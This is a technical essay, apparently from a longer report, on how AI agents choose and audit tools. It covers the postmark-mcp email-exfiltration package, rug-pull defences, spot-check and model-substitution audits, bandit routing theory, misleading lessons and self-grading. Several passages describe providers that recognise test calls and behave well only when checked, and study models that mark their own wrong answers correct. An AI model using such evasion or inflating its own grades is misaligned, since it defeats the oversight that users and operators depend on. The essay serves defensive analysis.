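In September 2025, a developer uploaded a package called `postmark-mcp` to npm, a public store of JavaScript software. It was an MCP server that let an agent send email through the delivery company Postmark. The developer had copied the name and code of a genuine Postmark project, but Postmark was not involved. Postmark stated that the developer built trust over 15 versions and then, in version 1.0.16, secretly copied users' emails to an outside server. Koi, the security company that found the change, traced it to a single added line, which put the developer's address in the hidden BCC field of every message. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, lists the same version and method.

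The scale of the theft is much less certain. Koi describes a tool that had become part of developers' daily work, but The Hacker News (2025) dates the upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September, which leaves about two days of normal service. Koi estimates that 3,000 to 15,000 emails leaked each day, but admits that this is a guess. It assumes that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, each by an organisation sending 10 to 50 emails a day. The Hacker News counts 1,643 downloads in total.

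An agent using the tool would have seen nothing odd, because the tool sent emails as before. The extra recipient showed up only in the email logs. When the developer deleted the package from npm, new installations stopped, but the copies already on users' machines kept working.

### Pinning the definition or watching the behaviour

One defence is to pin a tool's definition so that any later change requires new approval. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes an extension to MCP that does this.

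1. The provider writes a definition with the tool's name, description, input format, version and permissions, and signs it with a secret key.
2. The agent's software checks the signature against the provider's public key and asks the user to approve the tool.
3. It stores the version number and a hash, a short code computed from the definition that changes if anyone edits the text.
4. When it meets the tool again, it compares the two. A new version or a different hash triggers another request for approval.

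This would catch a provider that rewrites its description after approval. But the hash covers the definition and, optionally, the format of the service behind it, not the code. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a wallpaper tool that keeps its old version number and starts uploading the user's financial documents. If the provider changed only the code, the hash would stay the same and the user would get no warning.

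The added line in `postmark-mcp` didn't have to change the definition either. If the definition had carried a new version number, the user would have been asked to approve the tool again but would have seen nothing suspicious. The signature might have helped more, since an impostor can't sign with Postmark's key. But the agent's software would have had to refuse unsigned tools, and Postmark had not published its own server on npm at the time. ETDI is still a design with demonstration code, and the paper reports no tests against attacks.

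Pinning the code itself gives better protection for a tool that runs on the user's own machine. Anyone who stayed on version 1.0.15 never received the extra line, though staying on an old version also means missing security fixes. A user can't pin the code of a remote tool, because the provider runs it.

*MCPShield* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) monitors the behaviour of the server that provides a tool. Before first use, a language model writes test calls and judges whether the results fit the tool's description. During each call, the server runs in a closed environment that blocks access to files and network addresses outside a permitted list and records what the server does. After several calls, the model compares recent records with early ones.

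In tests on 76 malicious servers with six models, the defence raised the average share of attacks stopped from 10.05% to 95.30%. The table gives the results for rug pulls, which succeeded every time without the defence. The last column shows how often the defence wrongly rejected honest servers.

| Model | Rug pulls stopped | Caught before use | Caught during a call | Caught afterwards | Honest servers rejected |
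|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 91.3% | 55.0% | 35.0% | 1.4% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.5% | 14.6% | 54.2% | 26.7% | 3.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 78.5% | 2.4% | 58.3% | 17.9% | 3.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 97.5% | 33.8% | 46.3% | 17.5% | 18.8% |
| MiniMax M2 | 83.7% | 22.4% | 43.6% | 17.8% | 12.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 92.2% | 23.8% | 45.0% | 25.0% | 29.4% |

Testing before use caught only about a quarter of the rug pulls on average, which is unsurprising because these tools turn bad later. Watching the calls caught almost half. Reviewing past calls caught another 18%, but by then some of the damage may already have happened. The test calls also carry a flag that marks them as mock calls, so a server that can read the flag could behave well whenever it appears.

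Zhou and colleagues describe the rejection rates for honest servers as low, but some models reject so many honest servers that the system would be hard to use. Suppose 10 of 1,000 servers are malicious (an invented figure). GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-235B would each reject about nine of the ten, but GPT-4o mini would also reject 23 honest servers, and Qwen3-235B would reject 291. An operator would soon start ignoring Qwen3-235B's warnings.

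The experiment covers only servers that run locally, because outsiders can't monitor a remote provider's machines. Even a local server like `postmark-mcp` might have escaped detection. It had to contact Postmark to send email, and the stolen copy probably left through the same permitted connection, addressed to an extra recipient. A guard that checked only files and network addresses would have missed it, though a model that read the whole request might have caught it.

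### What a spot check can catch

A provider that cheats on a random share of calls can't avoid a random check. Suppose it cheats on a share ρ of calls and the operator checks a share q, each independently. Any given call is then both bad and checked with probability qρ, so over n calls

P(catching at least one bad call) = 1 − (1 − qρ)ⁿ.

If 10% of 1,000 calls to a provider are bad and the agent checks a random 2% of them, the chance of catching at least one bad call is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%. This takes about 20 checks and assumes that each one correctly shows whether the call was bad.

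The same check may also deter cheating. If the provider saves half a cent on each bad call, it saves 50 cents in total. With an 86% chance of being dropped, it still loses money on average if the customer's future business is worth more than about 58 cents.

If the provider recognises every checked call, it can answer those properly and cheat only on the rest. The chance of catching it is zero, however many calls the operator checks. If the provider recognises nine checks in ten, the chance is 1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.01)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 18%. Keeping the probes secret, as ProbeID does, prevents a provider from memorising the answers, but it doesn't help much if the probes look nothing like users' requests.

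A better approach is to choose the calls to check after the answers have arrived. The router could store every ferry answer and later compare a random 2% with the harbour authority's record of departures. The provider must then answer each question before anyone decides whether to check it. It can still cheat on questions it guesses the operator can't check, such as those about an island whose harbour keeps no public record.

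Most checks are also less conclusive than the formula requires. In the earlier example, C's large index misses one question in ten and its small index two in ten. Using the small one for 10% of requests raises the overall error rate from 10% to only 11%. An operator who wants an 80% chance of detecting that difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, needs about 5,700 checked answers. (A router that scores answers correctly would treat C as a provider that is right 89% of the time and choose accordingly. The customer's complaint is about paying for 90%.)

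### Which model is answering?

Researchers have studied this kind of cheating most closely in companies that sell access to language models, which can secretly answer with a cheaper model than the customer paid for. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe how such a company could still pass an audit. Its software would send any request that matches a known test question to the genuine model and the rest to the substitute. The researchers argue this point but don't measure it, so it is unclear how reliably a company could recognise less familiar tests.

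A provider that swaps in a cheaper model may not need to behave differently when tested, because the swap can be hard to detect. Quantisation, a common way to save money, stores a model's parameters with fewer bits. Qwen2-72B scored 82.17% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and its 8-bit version scored 81.99%. Classifiers trained to distinguish text written by full models from text written by their 8-bit versions did no better than guessing. Customers who care only about such scores would lose little from the swap, but it could still change the model's behaviour in ways that no benchmark covers.

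Mixing the two models makes detection harder still. Cai and colleagues tried a statistical test that compares the audited responses as a group with a sample from the genuine model. When 20% of the responses came from the 8-bit version, the test raised an alarm about as often as it would for an honest company. Comparing outputs word for word doesn't work either. Across 100 questions, the responses from online services never exactly matched those of the same model on the researchers' own machine, even with random variation switched off.

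To make the test harder to recognize, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses real users' questions from a public collection of chats. The auditor sends each question once to the provider and 100 times to a genuine copy of the model. The auditor then scores each response by how unlikely the genuine model would be to produce it, and records where the provider's response ranks among the other 100. If it scores higher than 90 of them, its rank is 0.9. Across many questions, the ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the provider is running the genuine model, and bunch up if it has substituted another.

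The researchers measured the test's detection rate at every level of substitution from none to all and averaged the results. With 100 questions, the average was 0.39 to 0.64 for 4-bit versions of three models, and 0.86 or higher when the model was given a hidden instruction to ignore its safety rules. For the 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, the average was 0.05, no better than the false-alarm rate. The researchers haven't tested the method against a company that knows how it works and sends the most revealing questions to the genuine model.

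An unusual result doesn't prove that a company is cheating. Honest companies may run the same model at a different temperature (a setting for how varied the text is), discourage repetition, or add their own instructions, often without saying so. In *API-TAIL*, a company preprint from October, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish these choices from partial substitution. They reason that a changed setting shifts all the responses together, whereas a substitute model produces individual responses that stand out.

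For each response, the auditor runs the genuine model over the text and calculates

z = [sum of (s − H)] / √(sum of σ²).

Here, s measures how surprising each token was, H is the expected surprise under the model's predictions at that point, and σ² is the variance of that surprise. A typical response has a z near 0. The audit then takes three steps.

1. It finds the temperature at which the z scores of all the responses add up to as close to zero as possible. This removes most of the shift that comes from the company's settings.
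2. It counts the responses whose z is still above 3.
3. It compares the count with a threshold that allows for 16 to 19 honest configurations. The thresholds ranged from 5 to 8 responses in 200.

Mei and colleagues tested 26 honest services that used ordinary settings. The false-alarm rate was below 1% for most of them and never above 6.9%. If the auditor's honest configurations omitted the settings that discourage repetition, the audit flagged the model developer's own service 26.9% of the time. One company that openly adds its own instructions still triggered an alarm in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones.

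The table shows how often 200 requests were enough to detect a company that answered 10% of them with something other than the advertised Qwen3.8-27B. The researchers made these mixtures themselves by combining real responses.

| Substitute | Detected, short replies | Detected, long replies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B from another company | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from the developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
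| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |

Tests easily detect the substitution of an unrelated model but may almost always miss the previous version of the same model. With long replies from the developer's platform, detection reached only 7%, even with 400 requests and a substitution rate of 25%. The rank-based test did worse under the same conditions. After Mei and colleagues set its threshold to tolerate all the honest configurations, it detected none of the substitutions they tried at a 10% rate.

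Such an audit costs less than 16 US cents in request fees and takes a few minutes of computing, so it is practical to repeat. But a weekly audit with a 6.9% false-alarm rate would flag an honest company three or four times a year, so an alarm should lead to a second audit before the router drops the company. The method could also score responses that users have already received, so the company would have no separate test to recognise.

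Both methods need a copy of the genuine model, so they can't be used to check companies that keep their models private. They can't check a search service either, because nobody outside the company has a copy of its index. Cai and colleagues see more promise in trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that can certify which software and model they are running. In their test with 64 requests at once, using one reduced the number of tokens processed per second by about 3%. A certificate could show which search program C runs, but C could still return last winter's timetable. The provider also has to agree to offer the certificate.

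### Guarantees against any behaviour

A router can limit its losses however the providers behave, without having to detect cheats. The classic example is EXP3, from *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* by Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002). It gives each provider a weight and picks one at random, favoring higher weights but leaving every provider at least a small chance. It then divides the answer's score by the probability of picking that provider and uses the result to raise the provider's weight. If a provider had a 20% chance of being picked, a right answer counts as 1 / 0.2 = 5, which makes up for the four times in five when the router would have picked another provider and got no information about this one.

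The randomness is essential. UCB always calls the provider with the highest score, so a provider that knew the scores could tell when its turn was coming. EXP3 makes no assumption about where the scores come from, and with K providers and T calls its average regret is at most

2.63 × √(T × K × ln K).

For three providers and 10,000 calls, this comes to about 480 right answers, or just under 5% of the total. For 300 calls it is 83, more than a quarter, so the guarantee is weak over short periods. The guarantee also compares the router only with the best single provider over the whole period. If A is good in the morning and B in the afternoon, both have a mediocre average. A router that uses a sliding window may then do much better than either.

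Many providers behave normally except during an occasional attack. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) analyses this case. In its model, each provider's scores follow a fixed distribution, but an adversary can alter them. The total corruption, C, is the sum of the largest change to any provider's score in each round. Making 50 wrong answers look like successes gives C = 50.

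If the router knows C, it can allow for the worst case. After n calls to a provider, the adversary can have moved its average by at most C/n. To tell apart two providers whose quality differs by Δ, the router therefore needs roughly C/Δ extra calls, and each one to the worse provider loses Δ. The extra loss is about

(C/Δ) × Δ = C.

With C = 50 and a gap of 0.1, that means around 500 extra calls and 50 lost answers, ignoring constant factors. When C is unknown, the method runs several learners in parallel and gives some of them only a small random share of the calls. These learners are slower but are exposed to little of the corruption, and when one of them rules out a provider, the faster ones must drop it too. The regret still grows in proportion to C, but with larger factors. Lykouris and colleagues also prove that an algorithm that is nearly optimal without corruption can't avoid this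 linear growth.

The bound is reassuring if an attack is brief. But if somebody falsifies a tenth of the scores for as long as the router runs, C grows in proportion to the number of calls, and the bound allows the router to keep losing a fixed share of its answers.

### Low regret, poor service

Regret is measured against what the providers actually delivered, so it doesn't count any quality they held back. Suppose A could answer 90% of questions correctly, B 80% and C 60%, but all three save money by getting only 30% right. The router's regret is close to zero whichever provider it calls, yet the user gets 300 right answers in 1,000 instead of the 900 that A could have given.

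*Multi-Armed Bandit Problems with Strategic Arms* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) shows that competition can fail to stop this, even though A could attract almost every call by offering slightly more than the others if they did not react. In the paper's model, a provider that receives a call earns a private reward, passes part of it on to the user and keeps the rest. The providers can share the calls among themselves while passing on very little. If one of them tries to take more than its share, the others start offering far better answers and a router with low regret soon moves its calls to them, so a provider does not benefit from breaking the arrangement.

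They prove that for every algorithm with low adversarial regret, including EXP3, there are cases in which such an arrangement is nearly stable and the user's reward per call shrinks towards zero over time. A guarantee of low regret therefore can't rule out this arrangement, though providers won't always find it.

Their remedy resembles an auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. In simplified form, it works like this.

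1. Each provider reports the average quality it could deliver, after some trial calls if it doesn't know.
2. The router picks the provider with the highest report and tells it the second-highest one.
3. It sends that provider nearly all the remaining calls as long as its average quality stays at the second-highest level, and drops it if it falls short.
4. It keeps back a few calls as rewards for honest reports and for keeping the promise to the end.

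In the example, A wins and has to deliver 80%. The user gets about 800 right answers in 1,000, minus what is lost in the early rounds, and A keeps the benefit of the other 10 percentage points. If B claimed 95%, it would win but gain nothing, because it would have to deliver A's 90%, which it can't. A provider that understates its quality risks losing calls it could have served at a profit. Honest reporting is therefore each provider's best strategy whatever the others do, and the user is sure of getting roughly the second-best provider's quality.

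*Strategic Multi-Armed Bandit Problems Under Debt-Free Reporting* (Ben Yahmed, Calauzènes and Perchet, 2024) improves on this by requiring that a provider never pass on more in a round than it earned in that round. This suits tools, which can't make up for a bad answer with an impossibly good one later. The user still gets the second-best provider's average, and the total shortfall over T calls grows no faster than √(T log T), so the shortfall per call becomes negligible. The incentive is weaker, though, because honesty is a provider's best choice only when the others are honest too.

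Both mechanisms require the router to observe the exact quality it receives. With real tools, it often sees only a score from an automatic judge, and a strategic provider can tailor its answers to score well. A provider that delivers 60% but appears to deliver 80% would keep the contract. To enforce any promise, the router therefore needs conclusive checks on a random sample of answers, and the sample must be large enough to distinguish 80% from slightly less.

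The theory also assumes a fixed set of independent providers that have stable abilities and plan over a long, known number of calls. If one company owns both A and B, it can have B report 30%. A then has to match only C's 60%, and the user loses 200 right answers in 1,000. A provider that can return under a new name loses less by being dropped, and one that is about to close loses almost nothing. Few tools can report or negotiate a quality level, and a small customer can't promise enough future calls to make a company change how it works.

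The developer of `postmark-mcp` wouldn't have responded to any of these incentives, because the reward came from the stolen emails. A router that sent more calls in return for good service would only have given the developer more emails to steal.

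## How do an agent's own choices distort what it measures?

An agent can misjudge a tool even if the provider is honest and its service never changes, because the agent's choices affect the evidence. It learns nothing more about a tool it has dropped. It may record a chance failure as a lesson, or accept a wrong answer when it grades its own work. It may also slow a tool down by sending it so many calls.

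### One unlucky call

Suppose tool A succeeds on 90% of calls and tool B on 60%. An agent tries each tool once and from then on calls the one with the higher average. If A fails its trial and B succeeds, A's average is zero. B's average can never fall back to zero, so the agent never calls A again. The probability of this is

0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, or 6%.

The full risk is higher. Both trials fail 4% of the time, and if the agent then breaks ties at random, B gets the first success in 40% of those cases, which adds 1.6 percentage points. A can also fall behind later through chance failures.

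The record of an abandoned tool tends to make it look worse than it is. If a tool fails at first through bad luck, the agent stops calling it and its average stays too low, whereas after a lucky first success the agent keeps calling the tool and its average soon falls to the right level.

Staying with B loses 0.3 right answers per call, so over 10,000 calls the average loss is 0.06 × 0.3 × 10,000 = 180. An agent that always sends 5% of its calls to the tool with the lower average will discover its mistake after a few calls to A. But it then keeps sending 5% of its calls to B and loses 0.05 × 0.3 × 10,000 = 150 right answers, which is only slightly better than the average loss of 180.

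The agent does better if it explores less over time. If it calls the lower-rated tool on each of the first ten calls and with probability 10/t at call t after that, it makes about 79 exploratory calls in 10,000. It loses at most about 24 right answers through these calls, plus a few more while A's average is still too low. UCB, described earlier, also explores less as its evidence grows.

Language models often stop exploring too soon. Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, had an agent pass arithmetic questions to one of two peers, which answered correctly 60% and 50% of the time. The agent could see how often it had chosen each peer and how well each had done. In 30 runs of 50 rounds, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 tended to settle on one peer within the first few rounds, often the worse one, and stay with it. The upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm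 mostly chose the better one.

Fifty rounds are too few to identify the better peer reliably. Even an agent that gave each peer 25 questions would see the worse one ahead about one time in five. More seriously, the models rarely went back to check the other peer. In a larger test with four models of very different ability, GPT-5 chose the small Qwen model in 294 of 297 interactions, although it had been instructed to balance exploration and exploitation.

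Training on similar problems may not stop a model from permanently abandoning the best option. *Can large language models explore in-context?* described this pattern in 2024, and *When Greedy Wins* (2025) found that models did this more often after training on bandit problems than before.

An agent can also mistake its own habits for evidence of quality. *AutoTool* (Jia and Li, 2026) predicts an agent's next tool from the sequences in its past runs, which cuts the cost of running the model by up to 30%. If the software counted its own predictions as new evidence, a common sequence would become more common whether or not it worked. *AutoTool* therefore increases a sequence's frequency count only when the language model itself chose that sequence, and keeps a separate score that rises after successes and falls after failures.

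### Lessons from bad luck

Many agents write down lessons after a run and read them before the next one. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested whether such lessons base advice on chance results, and published and time-stamped the full protocol before collecting any data.

The experiment uses 256 invented settings for routine jobs, such as exporting sales records. Each has two interchangeable tools and a log of their last 180 to 365 runs. The better tool succeeded in 80% to 93% of its runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%. Each trial has three steps.

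1. In a scripted run, an agent uses one of the tools, which either succeeds or returns a temporary error.
2. A model writes a lesson from that run. It follows the instructions of ReasoningBank, a published memory system with one instruction for successes and another for failures.
3. A new session of the same model reads the log, the result of the last run and one note, then names the tool it would call first. The note is either the lesson or something else, such as an irrelevant fact.

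A single failure should hardly matter to a model that has the log. In one sample setting, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs and the worse one in 145. One more failure lowers the better tool's success rate from 84.2% to 83.8%, still far above the worse tool's 60.4%.

Across 11 models, however, the new session chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases when it read a lesson drawn from a chance failure of the better one, compared with 0.4% when it read either an irrelevant note or a lesson from a success. The failure lesson had almost no effect unless the last run was also reported as a failure. Lucky successes of the worse tool did little harm (0.4% with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note).

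The models differed widely. After a run with the better tool, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse one, whether they read a lesson or the irrelevant note. The effect was about 5 percentage points for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 3 for GPT-6 Luna. The table shows how often the other six chose the worse tool after a chance failure.

| Model | Lesson from the failure | Irrelevant note | Lesson, writer reminded | Lesson, one instruction for all outcomes |
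|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 4.3% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 0.0% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 0.0% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 0.0% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 6.3% |

The last two columns show two remedies. The first is a reminder to judge the decision by what the agent knew before the outcome. In the second, the writer gets the same instruction after successes and failures, and may conclude that nothing needs to change. The remedies lowered the average across all 11 models to 7.5% and 3.1% respectively, but neither clearly helped Mistral.

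ReasoningBank's instruction for failures may be part of the cause. The instruction is to explain why the run failed and how to recover, which implies that the agent did something wrong. In three example lessons, the writer advised switching tools after an error within a run, and the agent applied this advice to its first call in the next session. Nakayashiki didn't measure how common such lessons were.

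The effect was 4.2 percentage points in the half of the settings where the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events, and 18.1 in the other half. Without that statement, a recent failure could mean that the tool is still broken, so switching isn't clearly a mistake. But with the sample figures, one failure multiplies the odds of a complete breakdown by 1 / 0.158 ≈ 6.3, and switching is the better choice only if the agent had put the chance of a breakdown at about 6% or more before the failure. That estimate is hard to justify when the agent also reads that the log has been stable for months and that both tools are working today.

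The remedies may have a drawback that the experiment couldn't reveal, because none of its failures was a sign of a real problem. A writer that attributes every failure to chance might also ignore a tool that has stopped working, and most models in Ye's card-sorting test already had trouble with such changes. A real agent may also have no log to check the lesson against. If a lesson keeps it from calling A, it won't get new results from A that could show the lesson is wrong.

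Kimi K3 and Grok 4.7 almost never obeyed a planted note that simply ordered them to use the worse tool, but their own lessons still misled them. Tests with planted instructions would therefore have missed this problem in these two models.

### Marking its own work

Some agents grade the results of their calls themselves, and others leave the grading to another model, as Chu and colleagues' router does. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) had three models grade their own answers to factual questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 41% and GPT-5.4-mini 54%. These models weren't grading a tool's answers, but an agent that has already accepted a tool's wrong answer is probably also prone to marking it as correct.

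Suppose a grader accepts every right answer and a share g of the wrong ones. A tool with accuracy p then gets

recorded accuracy = p + (1 − p) × g.

With g = 0.41, tools that are right 90% and 60% of the time score 94% and 76%. The better tool still ranks first, but the gap shrinks from 30 to 18 points, and the agent needs about twice as many calls to detect it.

A less accurate tool can score higher if its errors are more convincing. Suppose tool A is right 80% of the time and the grader accepts a tenth of its errors, while tool B is right 70% of the time and the grader accepts seven-tenths of its errors. A scores 82% and B scores 91%, so the agent will prefer B.

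These errors can build up when the agent stores its accepted answers and learns from them. Take an agent that gets 40% of tasks wrong with a clean memory and accepts 41% of its errors. At first, the share of wrong answers among those it accepts is

(0.4 × 0.41) / (0.4 × 0.41 + 0.6) ≈ 21%.

Wrong answers among an agent's trusted memories cause further mistakes. In a database task, Asadolahi and colleagues found that the error rate rose by about 3.8 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the share of trusted memories that were wrong. With that figure, their model predicts that the share of wrong memories will settle at about 30%.

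A second grader helps much only if its errors have different causes from the first grader's. Before any correction, the correlation between Haiku's stored grades and the truth was 0.22, where 1 is perfect. Adding GPT-5.4 as a second grader raised it to 0.32. Using the average of three GPT-5.4 models, whose errors overlapped with Haiku's, raised it to 0.27. A check that looked up outside evidence raised it to 0.81.

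Agents can still benefit from memories they graded themselves. On BIRD, a benchmark of database questions, an agent was right 52.4% of the time without memory and 54.0% with self-graded memory. Lowering the grades of memories that an independent check found suspicious raised accuracy to 56.9%.

### The agent as a source of delay

Let A take 100 + 400x milliseconds when it receives a share x of the router's requests, while B always takes 300. No other customers use either tool (the next section adds other agents). The average delay is

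x(100 + 400x) + (1 − x) × 300 = 300 − 200x + 400x².

| Share sent to A | A's delay | B's delay | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 ms (one test request) | 300 ms | 300 ms |
| 25% | 200 ms | 300 ms | 275 ms |
| 50% | 300 ms | 300 ms | 300 ms |
| 75% | 400 ms | 300 ms | 375 ms |
| 100% | 500 ms | 300 ms (one test request) | 500 ms |

A answers a test request in 100 ms while idle, but takes 500 ms once the router acts on that reading and sends it all the traffic. A router that keeps switching all its traffic to whichever tool was faster at the last reading will alternate between response times of 500 and 300 ms.

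A gradual router does better but overshoots the best split. Suppose it moves one percentage point of traffic to the faster tool for every 8 ms of difference. It starts with everything on B, measures a gap of 200 ms and moves 25% to A. That is the best split, but A still looks 100 ms faster, so the router goes on to 37.5%, then 43.75%, and finally settles at 50%. Each request moved to A is faster than it would have been at B, but that request also slows every other request at A.

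Performative prediction is the study of predictions that change what they predict, as when a traffic app reports a clear road and drivers fill it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, distinguish stable choices from optimal ones. To apply this to the router, write D(x, y) for the average delay it would predict for split x from readings taken under split y:

D(x, y) = x(100 + 400y) + (1 − x) × 300.

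- A split s is **stable** if no other split looks better on the readings that s produces, so that x = s minimises D(x, s). Here s = 0.5, because both tools then take 300 ms and every split has the same predicted delay.
- A split is **optimal** if it has the lowest delay once the router really uses it, so that it minimises D(x, x). Here that is 0.25.

At a stable split, the data give the router no reason to change, although a better split exists. At the optimal split, the router measures 200 ms for A and 300 ms for the other option, so it would predict that moving everything to A would lower the average to 200 ms. The average would actually rise to 500 ms.

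A router can check from its own readings whether its split is stable. Confirming that the split is optimal is much harder, because that depends on what would happen under every other split (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*). *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) therefore has the learner deliberately try different choices and use everything it observes after each one, not just the overall score.

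In this example, two splits are enough. If A takes 140 ms with 10% of the traffic and 300 ms with 50%, the router can work out the line 100 + 400x. For a tool that takes a + bx and an alternative that always takes c, the best share is

x = (c − a) / (2b),

which is half the share that equalises the delays. Real services rarely slow down in a straight line, so a router would need to test more splits. The gain here is also modest, 25 ms or about 8%, but it costs nobody anything, since no request takes longer than 300 ms.

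### Regret when the tools react

Ordinary regret can be misleading when a tool reacts to the router's choices. Suppose the router sends 1,000 requests to B, which takes 300 seconds in total. A would have answered any one of them in 100 ms, so ordinary regret is 200 ms per request, or 200 seconds in total. But A slows down as it receives more requests, and sending it all 1,000 would have taken 500 seconds. Ordinary regret correctly measures the time saved by switching a single request to A, but it can't be added up to predict the effect of switching them all.

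Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, propose policy regret instead. Let f(t) be the loss at step t, which may depend on all the choices x(1), …, x(t) so far, and let y be the best fixed alternative under each definition. Then

ordinary regret = sum over t of [f(t; x(1), …, x(t)) − f(t; x(1), …, x(t−1), y)]

policy regret = sum over t of [f(t; x(1), …, x(t)) − f(t; y, …, y)].

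Policy regret compares the agent with one that had chosen y from the start. If the only alternatives are sending all traffic to A and sending all traffic to B, the router that used B has zero policy regret. If it could also have split its traffic, its policy regret is 25 ms per request.

Arora and colleagues prove that no algorithm can keep policy regret low in every environment, using a case in which the first choice determines all later outcomes. Suppose every provider permanently refused customers whose first call was to B. An agent that started with B would fail on every later call, but its ordinary regret would be zero because all its options would by then be equally bad.

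An agent can bound its regret if the environment reacts only to its last m choices. It holds each choice for a block of calls longer than m and learns from the block's average. If a tool's queue takes 20 calls to adjust, the previous choice affects at most 10% of the readings in a block of 200. But with blocks that long, 10,000 calls give the agent only 50 observations. The bound on regret grows with T^(2/3) instead of √T, where T is the number of calls. For 10,000 calls, that is 464 instead of 100, before constant factors. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) shows that T^(2/3) is the best attainable rate when switching is penalized and the agent sees only the results of its own choices.

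The router could use such blocks to test the five splits in the table. Trying each for 200 requests gives an average delay of 350 ms over the 1,000 requests, 50 ms more than an even split would. Using the best split afterwards saves 25 ms per request compared with an even split, so the router makes up the time lost in testing after another 2,000 requests.

### Random allocation and held-out checks

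A router that sensibly saves its best tool for hard questions can make that tool look worse than a weaker one. Suppose tool A answers 80% of hard questions and 98% of easy ones correctly, while tool B answers 60% and 95%. B is cheaper, so the router saves money by sending it the easy questions and sending only the hard ones to A. A's measured accuracy is then 80% and B's is 95%, so B looks better even though A is more accurate on both kinds of question.

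The router can correct this by assigning some questions at random. If it sets aside a tenth of all questions and picks the tool for each by coin toss, both tools get the same mix. With equal numbers of hard and easy questions, A scores 89% on this random sample and B scores 77.5%. The router has to keep these results separate from the rest, or weight every result by the inverse of the probability that it would choose that tool, as EXP3 does. To measure the effect of load, it should randomise the split between tools for whole blocks of time, because sending a few extra requests to A shows only how A performs under its present load.

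An agent can test a written lesson in the same way, by using it in a random half of its runs. Suppose the lesson recommends a tool that succeeds 60% of the time over one that succeeds 90% of the time. About 29 runs with the lesson and 29 without it give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Following the lesson in half of these runs causes about nine extra failures. Detecting a difference between 80% and 85% takes about 900 runs with the lesson and 900 without it, so most agents can't detect small effects.

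Random allocation can't correct for a lenient grader, which will accept the same wrong answers however the router chose the tool. To correct for leniency, an operator needs held-out checks against a source the grader didn't use, such as the random comparison with the harbour authority's record described earlier. Suppose the grader accepts 182 of 200 answers from B, but only 140 of the 200 match the record. B's score of 91% is then about 21 points too high, give or take about 6 points. If the same check shows that A's score is only 2 points too high, the router can correct both scores before comparing them.

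The agent must not learn from the checked answers. If it writes lessons from them, or if the operator keeps adjusting the grader until the grader does well on them, they no longer show how the agent does on new questions. The operator then has to draw a fresh sample.

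## What happens when many agents choose among the same tools?

A router can learn how its own traffic slows a provider down if it is the provider's only customer. This is much harder when thousands of other agents use the same provider, because their requests also add to the delay. Agents can also herd, moving to the same provider because they interpret the same signal in the same way. Herding can overload one provider while another is idle.

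### How a correct report causes a jam

Suppose 100 agents each send one search per second, and providers A and B can each answer 60 per second. A public status page, updated every ten seconds, shows how many requests each provider is receiving.

1. The page lists 45 requests per second for A and 55 for B, so all 100 agents choose A.
2. A receives 40 more requests per second than it can answer. After ten seconds, 400 requests are waiting at A, and B has nothing to do.
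3. The page updates and all the agents move to B. A clears its backlog in about seven seconds, while a new one builds up at B.
4. The next update sends everyone back to A.

Every report was correct when it appeared. Together, the two providers can answer 120 requests per second, and an even split would keep both below their limits. When the agents herd, the last requests to join a queue wait almost seven seconds. If the agents give up after five seconds, a quarter of all requests time out.

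In *Practical Load Balancing for Content Requests in Peer-to-Peer Networks*, Roussopoulos and Baker simulated this cycle with 1,024 computers that requested files from ten hosts of different sizes. Each computer chose hosts at random, with probability proportional to the spare capacity each host reported. An overloaded host reported no spare capacity, lost all its traffic, recovered, and then received a surge of new requests. Total demand was 80% of total capacity, yet about 40% of requests reached an already overloaded host when hosts reported every second, and about 80% did when they reported every ten seconds. The swings disappeared when demand fell below about 60% of capacity, so a lot of spare capacity prevents the problem, but it costs money.

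### When does delay make a useful signal harmful?

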